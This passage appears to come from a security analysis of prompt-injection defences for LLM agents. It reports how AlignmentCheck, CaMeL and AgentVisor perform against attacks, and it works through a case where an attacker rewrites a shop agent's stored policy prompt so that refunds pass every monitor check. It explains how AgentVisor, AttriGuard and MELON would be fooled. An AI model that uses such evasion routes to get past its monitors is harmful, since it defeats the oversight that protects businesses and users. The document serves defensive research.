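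Adding AlignmentCheck, a model that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, reduced the rate only to 45.4%. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and sent the other 14 to a person for approval. In 13 of those 14, it gave a reason unrelated to the attack, which could mislead the reviewer. The strictest version of CaMeL stopped every attack by tracking where each value came from, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 86.5% to 36.5%.

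Choi and colleagues did not test AgentVisor, MELON or AttriGuard. AgentVisor's integrity check might catch a value that contradicts the user's request. But if the user left the agent to find the value, the history that the visor uses for comparison could already contain the false value.

### When someone has changed the policy

Every checker needs a trustworthy statement of the task. Ying and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot modify the system instruction, as do He, Zhu and colleagues. In a third paper, Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only material the agent retrieves. None of these three threat models therefore covers an attacker who has changed the registry prompt.

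Suppose the shop's real policy allows a refund only if the customer returns the goods, and someone changes the stored prompt to allow refunds on request. A customer writes that they want their 40 euros back and are keeping the lamp. The agent follows the altered prompt and writes a refund call. If AgentVisor takes the policy from the same prompt, its checks should come out like this:

| AgentVisor's check | What the visor compares | With the real policy | With the altered policy |
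|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Use of the refund tool with the stored policy | Fails | Passes |
| Taint | The purpose of the refund with the customer's request | Passes | Passes |
| Integrity | The order number and amount with the request and order record | Passes | Passes |

In both cases, the visor correctly checks the action against the prompt it is given. Let $V(a, s)$ be 1 if action $a$ fits instructions $s$, and 0 otherwise. The shop needs $V(a, s^t)$, where $s^t$ is the original prompt, but the visor computes $V(a, s^p)$ from the poisoned prompt $s^p$. An agent that follows the poisoned prompt more faithfully therefore passes the check more reliably.

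AgentVisor may fail to enforce a refund limit even if the policy that sets it is sound. In AgentVisor's formal description, the suitability check receives the policy and the other two checks receive the refund amount, but no check receives both. The visor has both, so the actual program may still catch a refund above the limit, but a fixed permission rule in the application's code is more dependable.

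AttriGuard would probably miss the altered policy too, because both of its runs use the same system prompt and so the agent writes the refund call each time. If the application passes the customer's email to the agent as the user's request, MELON's masked run omits the email and probably produces no refund call. MELON then finds no match between the runs and allows the refund.

Checking actions against the user's request can still catch some altered prompts. MELON, Task Shield, AttriGuard's judge and AgentVisor's taint and integrity checks all do this, and AgentVisor's checks also use the history. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) uses a validator that compares each tool description with the user's original task and the steps it has already approved. If an altered prompt made the refund agent try to send customers' addresses to an outsider, a checker that used the request could block the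 call because no customer had asked for it.

The customer's request cannot replace rules that protect the shop from its own customers. A refund without a return matches a request for money, but the customer cannot decide whether the shop owes it. An altered prompt could also make the agent refuse valid refunds or misstate customers' rights. The agent would then reply without making a tool call, so these checkers would have nothing to block.

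The refund agent therefore needs a checker that uses the customer's request and a policy the attacker has not changed. The shop could give the checker its own copy of the policy, signed by a reviewer and stored outside the registry. It could protect the checker's prompt in the same way. Staff would have to update both copies of the policy whenever it changed. If they updated only the agent's prompt, the checker would block refunds that the new policy allows.
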